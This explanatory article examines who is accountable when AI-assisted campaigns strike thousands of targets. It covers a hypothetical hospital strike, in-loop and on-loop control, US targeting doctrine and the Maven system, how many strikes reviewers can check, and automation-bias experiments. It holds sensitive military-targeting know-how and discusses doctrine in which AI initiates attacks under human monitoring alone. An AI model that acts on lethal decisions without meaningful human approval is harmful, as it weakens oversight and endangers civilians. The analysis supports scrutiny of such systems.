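# Accountability when one commander oversees thousands of automated strikes

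## What does it mean to say that nobody is accountable for a strike?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. This software lets a small staff strike far more places in a day than any one officer could study. A person or body is accountable for a strike if they must explain it and bear consequences for it. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether anybody is accountable when one strike among thousands kills civilians by mistake. Those who think nobody is accountable speak of an accountability gap, meaning a serious wrong for which no person can fairly be held accountable.

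The idea is related to what philosophers call the "responsibility gap", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) traces to a 2004 work by Andreas Matthias. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put it in plain terms on 27 February 2026, after the company had refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he imagined "10 million drones all coordinated by one person or a small set of people" and called for a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". The question became a practical one the next day, when the United States struck a school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign that used AI to help choose targets, as recounted in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

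### A hospital among 10,000 targets

In a hypothetical air campaign, software selects 10,000 targets in ten days, and the commander's force strikes all of them. One is a working hospital, and patients and staff die in the strike. The database that feeds the software has no entry for the hospital, and the software classifies the building as military. Nobody meant to hit a hospital, nobody falsified a record, and the software ran as designed.

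The case works out at 1,000 strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds. That pace has a precedent, at least for a single day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

If the other 9,999 targets were lawful, the error rate, meaning the share of approved targets that are not lawful military targets, would be only one in 10,000. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to the accountability-gap argument by comparing machine mistakes with human ones, and he expects autonomous weapons to target more accurately than people do. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to him. A low error rate is a good reason to prefer one system to another, but it does not settle who answers to the families of the dead for the hospital. Amodei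 likewise treated reliability and oversight as separate worries.

### Five ways to answer for it

"Nobody is accountable" can be a modest claim or a sweeping one, depending on the kind of answering that the speaker has in mind.

A person is morally responsible for an act if they can rightly be praised or blamed for it, whether or not they are legally liable. Someone may deserve blame even if a court acquits them or no court could try them.

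Criminal accountability is much narrower, because a crime requires mens rea, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) states that serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes when individuals commit them deliberately or recklessly. Lawyers who write about an accountability gap often mean only a gap in criminal accountability. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, for instance, defines the gap as the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility for war crimes to individuals with little or no control over a weapon. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his control.

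Superiors within the armed force impose disciplinary accountability. They can reprimand an officer, take away his command or end his career. They can often do so because they have lost confidence in him, without proving that he intended harm.

Civil accountability means repairing harm. A government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, which according to Human Rights Watch includes compensation and rehabilitation. Those laws require attackers to take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify a target and to limit civilian harm. The hospital strike could breach this duty of precautions in attack, and leave the state owing money to the families, even if no individual had committed a war crime.

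Political accountability means that ministers and governments answer to legislatures and voters. It depends on legislatures and voters learning what happened. This is one reason the US Congress requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records.

A gap in one of these need not be a gap in all. Suppose prosecutors close the hospital case for lack of intent, but the air force removes the commander, the treasury compensates the families and the defence minister resigns. Nobody is criminally accountable, yet several people have answered for the strike. If the treasury pays and nothing else happens, an institution has answered for the strike but no person has, so the gap remains under the definition above.

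The word "fairly" in that definition matters because punishing the wrong person does not close a gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category he had no means of checking. A gap also differs from impunity. If a general knew about the hospital and his government refuses to prosecute him, someone could fairly answer for the strike, but the authorities have let him off. The accountability-gap argument concerns cases in which honest and willing investigators look for the person who should answer and do not find one.

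### Signing each strike, or switching the weapon on

Calling the 10,000 targets "machine-selected" leaves open what the humans did, and public debate often runs two arrangements together.

In one arrangement, an AI decision-support system finds, ranks or describes targets, and an approving officer, the person with delegated authority to approve a given strike, accepts or rejects each one. The United States says its campaign in Iran works this way. According to The New Indian Express, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Under this arrangement, an officer in the hospital case would have signed the order to strike.

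In the other, a person activates an autonomous weapon system, which then selects and attacks targets without a human approving each one. Its user may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explained in its coverage of the November 2026 United Nations talks on such weapons. These weapons need not be new or sophisticated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself. If the hospital were hit this way, the commander would have released the weapons over an area, perhaps days earlier, and no document would link any person to the hospital in particular.

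The usual shorthand is "the loop", meaning the process by which the system reaches a decision. The Congressional Research Service primer sets out the terms as they apply to Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- A human is in the loop if the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- A human is on the loop if the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
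- A human is out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, needs no further intervention from anyone.

A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes the 2023 text of the directive, which includes operator-supervised weapons in its definition. Having a human on the loop rather than in it matters for accountability because the hospital is then hit unless somebody acts, instead of being hit only if somebody does. Preventing the strike requires somebody to notice in time, which is difficult at one strike every 86 seconds.

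These labels describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers built it. The Altius drone, from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security notes that, according to Anduril's chief executive in 2023, an operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The phrase "specific groups of targets" makes the distinction even less clear. If a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original approval covers a hunt for single tanks, or whether the officer who gave it is accountable for what the swarm then hits.

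Official statements add to the confusion. A Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require this. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control of the weapon. Software that only draws up a list of targets is a separate matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House bill that would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning.

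When a weapon attacks by itself, an accountability gap arises for two reasons. The machine cannot form criminal intent, and the human decision came earlier, so a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system went on to do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the second problem "temporal displacement". Designers may have made the decisive choice even earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli observes that the rule for combining the drones' readings into one action is fixed before the swarm flies. Investigators can follow a chain of separate confirmations if each drone attacks only when its own targeting threshold is met. But if the operation counts as a success once enough drones get through, no single drone's conduct shows whether the whole operation was lawful.

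When a human signs every strike, there seems to be someone to hold accountable, and companies recommend human approval for that reason. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites IBM's view that a human in the loop helps to ensure that an actual person is accountable. Critics reply that the signature may mean very little. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, call human control over decision-support systems an illusion that leaves a "dangerous accountability chasm". A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal gives an example similar to the invented one, in which software mistakes a hospital for a command centre and a commander short of time accepts the suggestion.

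### The argument in four premises

Either way, the reasoning comes down to this:

1. A person answers for a strike only if he could have known what was wrong with it and could have stopped it.
2. Beyond some volume, no commander can examine each strike.
3. Nothing that the commander did examine revealed the fault.
4. Nobody else was in a position to catch it.

Therefore nobody answers for the strike.

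The argument depends on the premises together. The commander could not examine all 10,000 strikes, but he could still have examined this one, because he had time for some and the hospital might have been among them. Premise 3 meets this objection by adding that nothing he saw gave him cause to pick out the strike or to stop it. Premise 4 is then needed to extend the conclusion from the commander to everyone else, so that nobody answers for the strike.

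The argument depends most on premise 1, which ties accountability to knowledge and control. Armed forces do not generally work that way. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that militaries assign responsibility, both legally and institutionally, through command rather than direct control of each action. The Pentagon similarly told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". On this view, the commander is accountable for the strike on the hospital because the campaign was his. Premise 1 also covers only the strike, not the earlier choice to run 1,000 strikes a day, which he certainly knew about and perhaps could have refused. The premise could hold in criminal law but not in morality, or the reverse, because whether a court can convict a commander for a strike he never examined is a separate question from whether anyone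 is to blame for a strike that nobody foresaw.

Premise 2 is a factual claim about what people can do. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, states outright that human beings cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. Whether that is true largely depends on what counts as examining a target. An officer can glance at a photograph in a few seconds, but he cannot trace where the intelligence came from in that time. The relevant measure is review time, the time a person spends examining one proposed strike before approving it. A commander with fifty approving officers has more review time available for each strike than a commander working alone, so it matters who approves strikes in real campaigns, and how fast. Studies of how many automated decisions one person can supervise should show roughly where the limit lies.

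Someone can accept premise 2 without accepting the conclusion. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He also told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable.

For premise 3, suppose the commander had opened the file on the hospital. The file draws on the database, which does not list the hospital, so he would have learned nothing from ten more minutes of reading. Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, as reported in the Lieber Institute article, holds that human decision-making stops being meaningful when people do not know where the information came from or how current it was. But the premise fails if the file held a clue, such as a recent photograph with ambulances in it, or if earlier mistakes had shown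 the commander that his database was unreliable. It also needs care where officers ignored a warning because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite evidence against it. Human review in Gaza, where Israeli forces used software to list targets, is a test case for both premise 2 and premise 3.

Premise 4 is the easiest premise to assume, but it is the hardest to establish because so many people contribute to a strike, including the analysts who maintain the database, the lawyers, the engineers, and the officers who set the pace. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites the number of people involved as one reason accountability becomes difficult with autonomous weapons. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where it is hard to blame any one person for an outcome because many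 people each contributed a little to it. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that none of these people could have caught the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls that condition an "active responsibility" gap, in which no one is positioned to prevent the harm. Testing the premise against the Minab school strike means asking whether each person and office involved could have prevented it.

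Even if all four premises hold, they show only that no individual person is accountable. They would rule out holding the state, the military or the software supplier accountable only if premise 4 were also true of organisations. Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe arrangements that people chose, and rules on volume, records or who must check the database might make any of them false. If no such rule could work, and premise 1 held for every kind of accountability, then volume alone would make individual responsibility meaningless.

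## Who approves a strike in an AI-assisted campaign, and how fast?

In a large American air campaign, a senior commander or his delegate approves a list of targets. Other people decide which targets go on the list and what happens to each one after approval. The commander in the hypothetical campaign would therefore have shared these decisions with others.

The fullest public account of the process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for targeting that involves several armed services. The Pentagon replaced it in 2024 and again in April 2026 without publishing either new edition, so some details may have changed. The manual also describes how commanders should work, so it isn't evidence of what they did over Iran. The software at issue, the Maven Smart System, is built for the Pentagon by the American company Palantir and combines intelligence from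 many sources on one live map. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the military uses it in every combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs operations in a region.

### The hospital's path through the process

Before the war, staff at the combatant command keep a database of possible targets, and an analyst opens an electronic folder on the building, recording where it is and what it does for the enemy. In the hypothetical case, the mistake occurs at this stage, when the folder describes the hospital as a military site. The intelligence staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and should update it continuously. If anyone had put the hospital on that list, the strike could have been stopped. According to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*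 (Aftergood, 2016), a separate 230-page manual on this stage warns that failing to exercise "due diligence" can, in extreme cases, cause strategic harm to the United States.

Maven now does much of the searching. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then accept or correct the label. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Those sources would help protect the hospital only if one of them showed what the building was and somebody checked that information against the folder.

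Intelligence agencies outside the command may next check the folder, an optional step the military calls vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would overload the agencies, and they reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or may also have a civilian use. A folder that describes a barracks with no sign of doubt gives no reason for vetting. Even if the agencies doubted the description, their view would not bind the commander. A validation board then decides whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board can reject the hospital as a target, but its members rely on the same folder, which describes it as a barracks.

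Once the board accepts a target, the commander of the air, land, sea or special-operations forces can nominate it for attack in a coming period, usually the one covered by the next air tasking order. Staff merge the nominations into a ranked draft list and mark the point where they expect to run out of aircraft or munitions. A target below that line may escape attack for reasons unrelated to whether it is lawful. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can now generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It gained this ability when Palantir's software incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the government has since moved to replace.

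Specialists match the target with a weapon, working out how many bombs of which type would do the desired damage and where each should land. The attack stops if they find that nothing available would work or that the force has no authority to strike in that country. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

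Trained staff also estimate the harm to civilians. The commander may not decide by this estimate alone, and if it exceeds a threshold set for the region, he must refer the target to the defence secretary or the president. Whether he has to refer it also depends on the folder. If the folder describes patients in the building as soldiers, the estimate may count the neighbours but not the patients, and so stay below the threshold.

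The commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and weapons and advises on the law. The lawyer can object, but the commander decides. According to CSIS's summary, Palantir's documents list six basic capabilities of Maven, which do not include estimating civilian harm or reviewing the legality of targets. The list is not exhaustive, so Maven may still play a part in either.

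The planners then brief the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation. He can approve the target list, reject it or approve it with changes. He normally hears a summary of the plan, so he has little reason to single out one building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the rest ineffective, which gives him a reason to leave the list alone.

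In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft and orders the strike, all in one interface. These demonstrations cannot show what authority that user would have in a war, or who else would have checked the target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

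The unit that receives the order plans its mission in detail. It should confirm that the target still matters and that the location is accurate, and it must identify the target before attacking. A pilot who saw ambulances outside could call off the strike. If the weapon is a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates, the kind that hit the school in Minab, there may be no one in a position to see them.

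Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including damage to civilians and their property, and recommend whether to attack again. They cannot prevent the first strike on the hospital, but they may be the first in the process to see evidence that did not come from the folder. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If the next list goes out before anyone has worked out why the force hit a hospital, the same database can lead to another mistaken strike.

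So reviewers have many chances to stop a strike but far fewer to discover that the folder is wrong. In most of the checks, they rely on the folder to judge whether the target is useful, lawful or feasible to hit. That supports premise 3, at least for targets that nobody looks at again before the attack. It counts against premise 4, because the people who wrote the folder and kept the no-strike list could have got the information right.

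### One commander or many?

The phrase "a single commander" is accurate for only part of this process. At the start of a campaign, the joint force commander sets the priorities, the standards for identifying a target and the limits of what his subordinates may approve. He can approve the target list himself or delegate that power. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe a coordination board that can approve targets if he authorizes it, usually led by his deputy, his operations director or a component commander. They want the board to keep a broad view and stay out of tactical detail.

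The air component commander, whose staff normally draw up the list, holds much of the practical authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains that the joint force commander delegates these powers. The same publication calls for "decentralized execution" and says airmen at all levels should be comfortable making decisions from the commander's intent if they lose contact with headquarters. Component commanders can normally change the plan on the day it is carried out.

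How far down the chain of command the decision goes depends heavily on when the force finds the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have time to put into a plan or a daily tasking order. Dynamic targeting covers those that they find, or decide to hit, too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating this distinction with the one between fixed and mobile targets. A hospital, for example, might be on a list for years before the war, or a drone might pick it out on the morning of the decision because of a radio signal or a line of vehicles.

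Dynamic targets go through a shorter version of the same checks. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, attack, and assess the result. The decision step includes validating the target, checking legal restrictions, estimating civilian harm and choosing a weapon, and staff may do these in parallel. The same general intelligence standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that such targets may have less detailed folders. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may go through nearly the whole sequence with much less outside approval.

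Only the joint force commander can designate a target as time-sensitive, which means accepting a higher risk to hit it quickly. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving the authority to attack it to the command post with the best information and direct communication with the crew. A target with high expected civilian harm can go to the president for approval. One campaign can therefore have approving officers at several levels, some deciding on a whole list of targets and others on a single vehicle.

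This delegation weakens premise 2 as a claim about the whole force, but it worsens the problem of many hands. The joint force commander still decides how many officers can approve strikes, what they must check and when they must refer a case to him.

### How much faster Maven makes the work

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon's drones collected more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software takes over the gathering, analysts could have more time to check each target. Commanders could also use the time saved to strike more targets with fewer people.

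The best-known measure suggests that AI can greatly reduce the staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison. It comes from outside researchers and not from Palantir, but it compares an exercise with a war, and it does not measure the error rate. If so few people can do the work, there are also far fewer who might notice that a target is a hospital.

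The claims about speed have weaker support, and none shows how long anyone spent approving a strike. CSIS calls the first day's strikes on Iran "a tenfold increase" over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the earlier figure. Its explainer also cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an anonymous official credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Admiral Cooper said AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds, but he was talking about "processes" in general.

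Some of the figures come from Maven's supplier, Palantir. It claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS relies partly on that claim to estimate about 80,000 users. Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, a Maven customer, said at Palantir's own conference that Maven does in one system what used to take eight or nine. CSIS also asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but this is hard to assess because CSIS gives no error rates from before and after Maven.

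### The pace over Iran

Both CSIS's explainer and the press give the figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Klare, the White House announced on 8 April 2026 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That averages about 340 a day. Excluding the first day, the average is about 325, or one target every four and a half minutes.

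A country that chooses when to start a war can attack from target lists that its staff have spent years preparing, and officers may have approved many of those targets weeks before the first strike. A fast pace on the first day therefore does not by itself mean that approvals were hasty. Later in the war, a larger share of targets is likely to be new, and the time between finding and striking them may be much shorter. The White House figures do not separate targets prepared before the war from those found during it.

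These figures count targets, so the number of approvals could be much lower or higher. One signature can approve a list of several hundred targets, and a single large base can need several decisions. The figures also don't show how many targets were lawful. The White House claimed that all were legitimate, but The New York Times and other outlets documented the destruction of civilian facilities.

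The time available to approve each target depends on how many officers share the authority to do it. One officer approving each target separately, working around the clock, would have had 86 seconds per target on the first day and about four and a half minutes afterwards. Fifty officers, each working twelve hours a day on nothing else, would have had 36 minutes per target on the first day and nearly two hours afterwards. Even at this pace, a force could have assigned enough officers to examine every target. The number of targets doesn't show whether the United States did so.

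### What the Iraq wars had already shown

Commanders oversaw large numbers of strikes long before Maven. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in 43 days, although many carried fuel or cargo and dropped no bombs. In 2003 the US Air Force counted almost 20,000 aimpoints (the exact spots where weapons should land) hit in about a month. No commander in either war could have examined every strike, so if volume alone creates an accountability gap, that gap existed by 1991.

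The comparison needs care because one target can have several aimpoints. Also, about four-fifths of the aimpoints in 2003 supported troops on the ground, where a pilot or a soldier could often see what was under attack. Without those, roughly 4,000 remain, or under 150 a day. The campaign against Iran looks much faster when compared with that number than with the full 20,000. So the rate of strikes far from any friendly soldier was probably new in 2026, though the total volume of force was not.

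Human reviewers can also miss a wrong target description when no AI is involved. On 13 February 1991, American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners had listed as a military command post, and killed hundreds of civilians inside. Senior commanders then took closer control of targets in the city, which were few enough for them to review personally. To review more than 300 targets a day this closely, commanders would have to either slow the campaign or trust more people with the decision.

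### The doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the revision does not currently let AI start attacks. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrasts them with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. According to the chapter, faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require the military to adopt completely autonomous systems.

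Other, more cautious passages warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and call for clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not supply. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KTVZ. Both statements describe present policy, while the new chapter concerns what may replace it.

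The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI, as KTVZ reports. The revised doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. Under the arrangement its new chapter describes, however, nobody would have to approve the strike on the hospital before it began. Investigators would have to ask the person monitoring the system why he did not stop the strike, and the commander why he thought one person was enough.

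## How many automated strike decisions can one person supervise?

A single officer reviewing every target in the hypothetical campaign would have 86 seconds for each, so a longer review requires more people or a slower campaign. The number of reviewers needed is the number of targets per day times the review time, divided by the hours each person works per day. For 1,000 targets a day and ten minutes per target, that is 167 hours of work, or 14 people on 12-hour shifts. The last column of the table shows what happens if the force keeps a single reviewer and slows the campaign to that person's speed.

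| Review time per target | Hours of work per day for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Days for one reviewer to get through 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 | 139 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 84 | 833 |

Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza. At that speed one person could keep up with the whole campaign, but at ten minutes per target they would fall far behind. So premise 2, the limit on what a commander can examine, holds only if the force will neither pay for more reviewers nor accept fewer strikes. The force could also examine only a random sample in depth, but most targets would then go without a proper review.

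Fourteen officers reviewing targets full-time would be a small number for a military that can strike 1,000 targets a day, but they would make up most of a targeting cell that AI had shrunk to about 20 people, as in the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises. About six people would be left for the cell's other work.

Fourteen reviewers is also a minimum, because it assumes that targets arrive at an even rate. Seven reviewers would be on duty at a time, and together they could review 42 targets an hour. The campaign produces almost exactly that many, so any surge creates a queue. If 80 targets arrived in one hour, the last would wait nearly another hour for review. If the target is a vehicle that may drive away, someone has to choose between risking its loss and cutting the review short.

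Even with ten minutes per target, a reviewer would rarely find a mistake. He would check 72 targets in a 12-hour day, so if one target in 10,000 were wrong, he would see a wrong one about once every 139 days. If one in 100 were wrong, he would still see fewer than one a day on average. As he learned that the software is nearly always right, he would find it harder to keep checking each target as though it might be wrong.

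### Taking a machine's advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly outside the military. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could switch their answer to match it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

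Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after advice from the AI when the round was harder. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested and trained added only 1.7 points.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching answers on its advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those who knew AI best. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much, while those who know more also know when to question it.

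These figures measure how far people relied on advice, which was often sensible because the advice was frequently right and the participants were bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. A trained analyst with a good reason for their own opinion might behave quite differently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore gave the same task to people with military training: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

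The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages understate the problem because they also count trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public. Cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

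Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right in the practice rounds against 52 percent for the public, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The groups may still have differed in other ways, because the public had taken the test three years earlier and fewer than half of the invited cadets chose to take part.

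Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite failing, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Both groups did this in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice in total. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it and therefore rejected no advice.

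Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of software would not necessarily have saved the aircraft.

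During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame the force's established practice of favouring the automated settings.

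Established practice matters for accountability. A soldier who leaves a weapon on the setting his superiors prefer may be following procedure, whatever he thinks of the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who adopted those procedures. In the hospital case, if investigators found that an officer had approved the strike without checking it, they would need to know whether anyone had expected him to check.

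### From the experiment to the command post

Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in rounds where the evidence needed to correct the AI was on the screen. They left out the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. An officer reading the hospital's folder is in much the same position as participants in those harder rounds. If he approves the strike, he may not be biased, and training him to resist automation bias would not help. The experiments apply to a different case, in which the folder includes a photograph of ambulances and the officer overlooks it because the software has already labelled the building.

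Even for that case, the percentages from the experiments probably don't carry over. The researchers made the AI wrong about half the time, so participants who paid attention had reason to doubt it. Real targeting software would be useless at that error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers would be worse at catching a more accurate system's mistakes, though it might still cause fewer wrongful strikes overall because it would make fewer mistakes.

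Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst using Maven sees the software's label first, so he may never form his own opinion. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people check the output independently. A system could do this by showing the reviewer the raw image before the label, though each review would take longer.

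Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure another kind of automation bias, in which people sometimes fail to act because a system gave no warning. This bias may be the greater danger in the hospital case, though. An officer used to seeing an alert whenever a target is near a protected site could take the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no hospital.

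Some conditions in a command post should make reviewers more careful than the people in these studies. Reviewers would normally have more than ten seconds, colleagues to consult and a lawyer nearby, and they would know that a mistake could kill people. Other conditions could make them less careful. The cadets took about 12 minutes to complete the survey, while staff at US Central Command rely on Maven every day, with superiors waiting for targets. Participants also learned immediately whether their practice answers were right, but an officer may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a strike was a mistake.

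The experiments give good reason to think that some reviewers will follow a machine even when they can see evidence that it is wrong, and some reason to hope that training reduces this. But we can't use them to estimate what share of mistaken strikes a human reviewer would stop. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants, more experienced officers and whole teams. A more realistic test would also include a few errors among hundreds of correct targets and run for a full shift.

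### One operator and a hundred robots

Some trials seem to show that one person can supervise far more machines than the review-time calculation would allow. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). Its aim was for small infantry units to use large teams of air and ground robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). At the last of six field experiments, in November 2021, one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones using a system from the defence company Raytheon. One user of a rival system, from Northrop Grumman, controlled 174 vehicles, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022).

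Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They belonged to the Raytheon-led team and measured the workload of its two operators, known as swarm commanders. Software combined sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech with other data to produce a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 scores were that high, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours of data. Julie Adams said in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that each period of overload lasted three to five minutes and typically came at a stressful moment, such as when high winds disrupted the drones.

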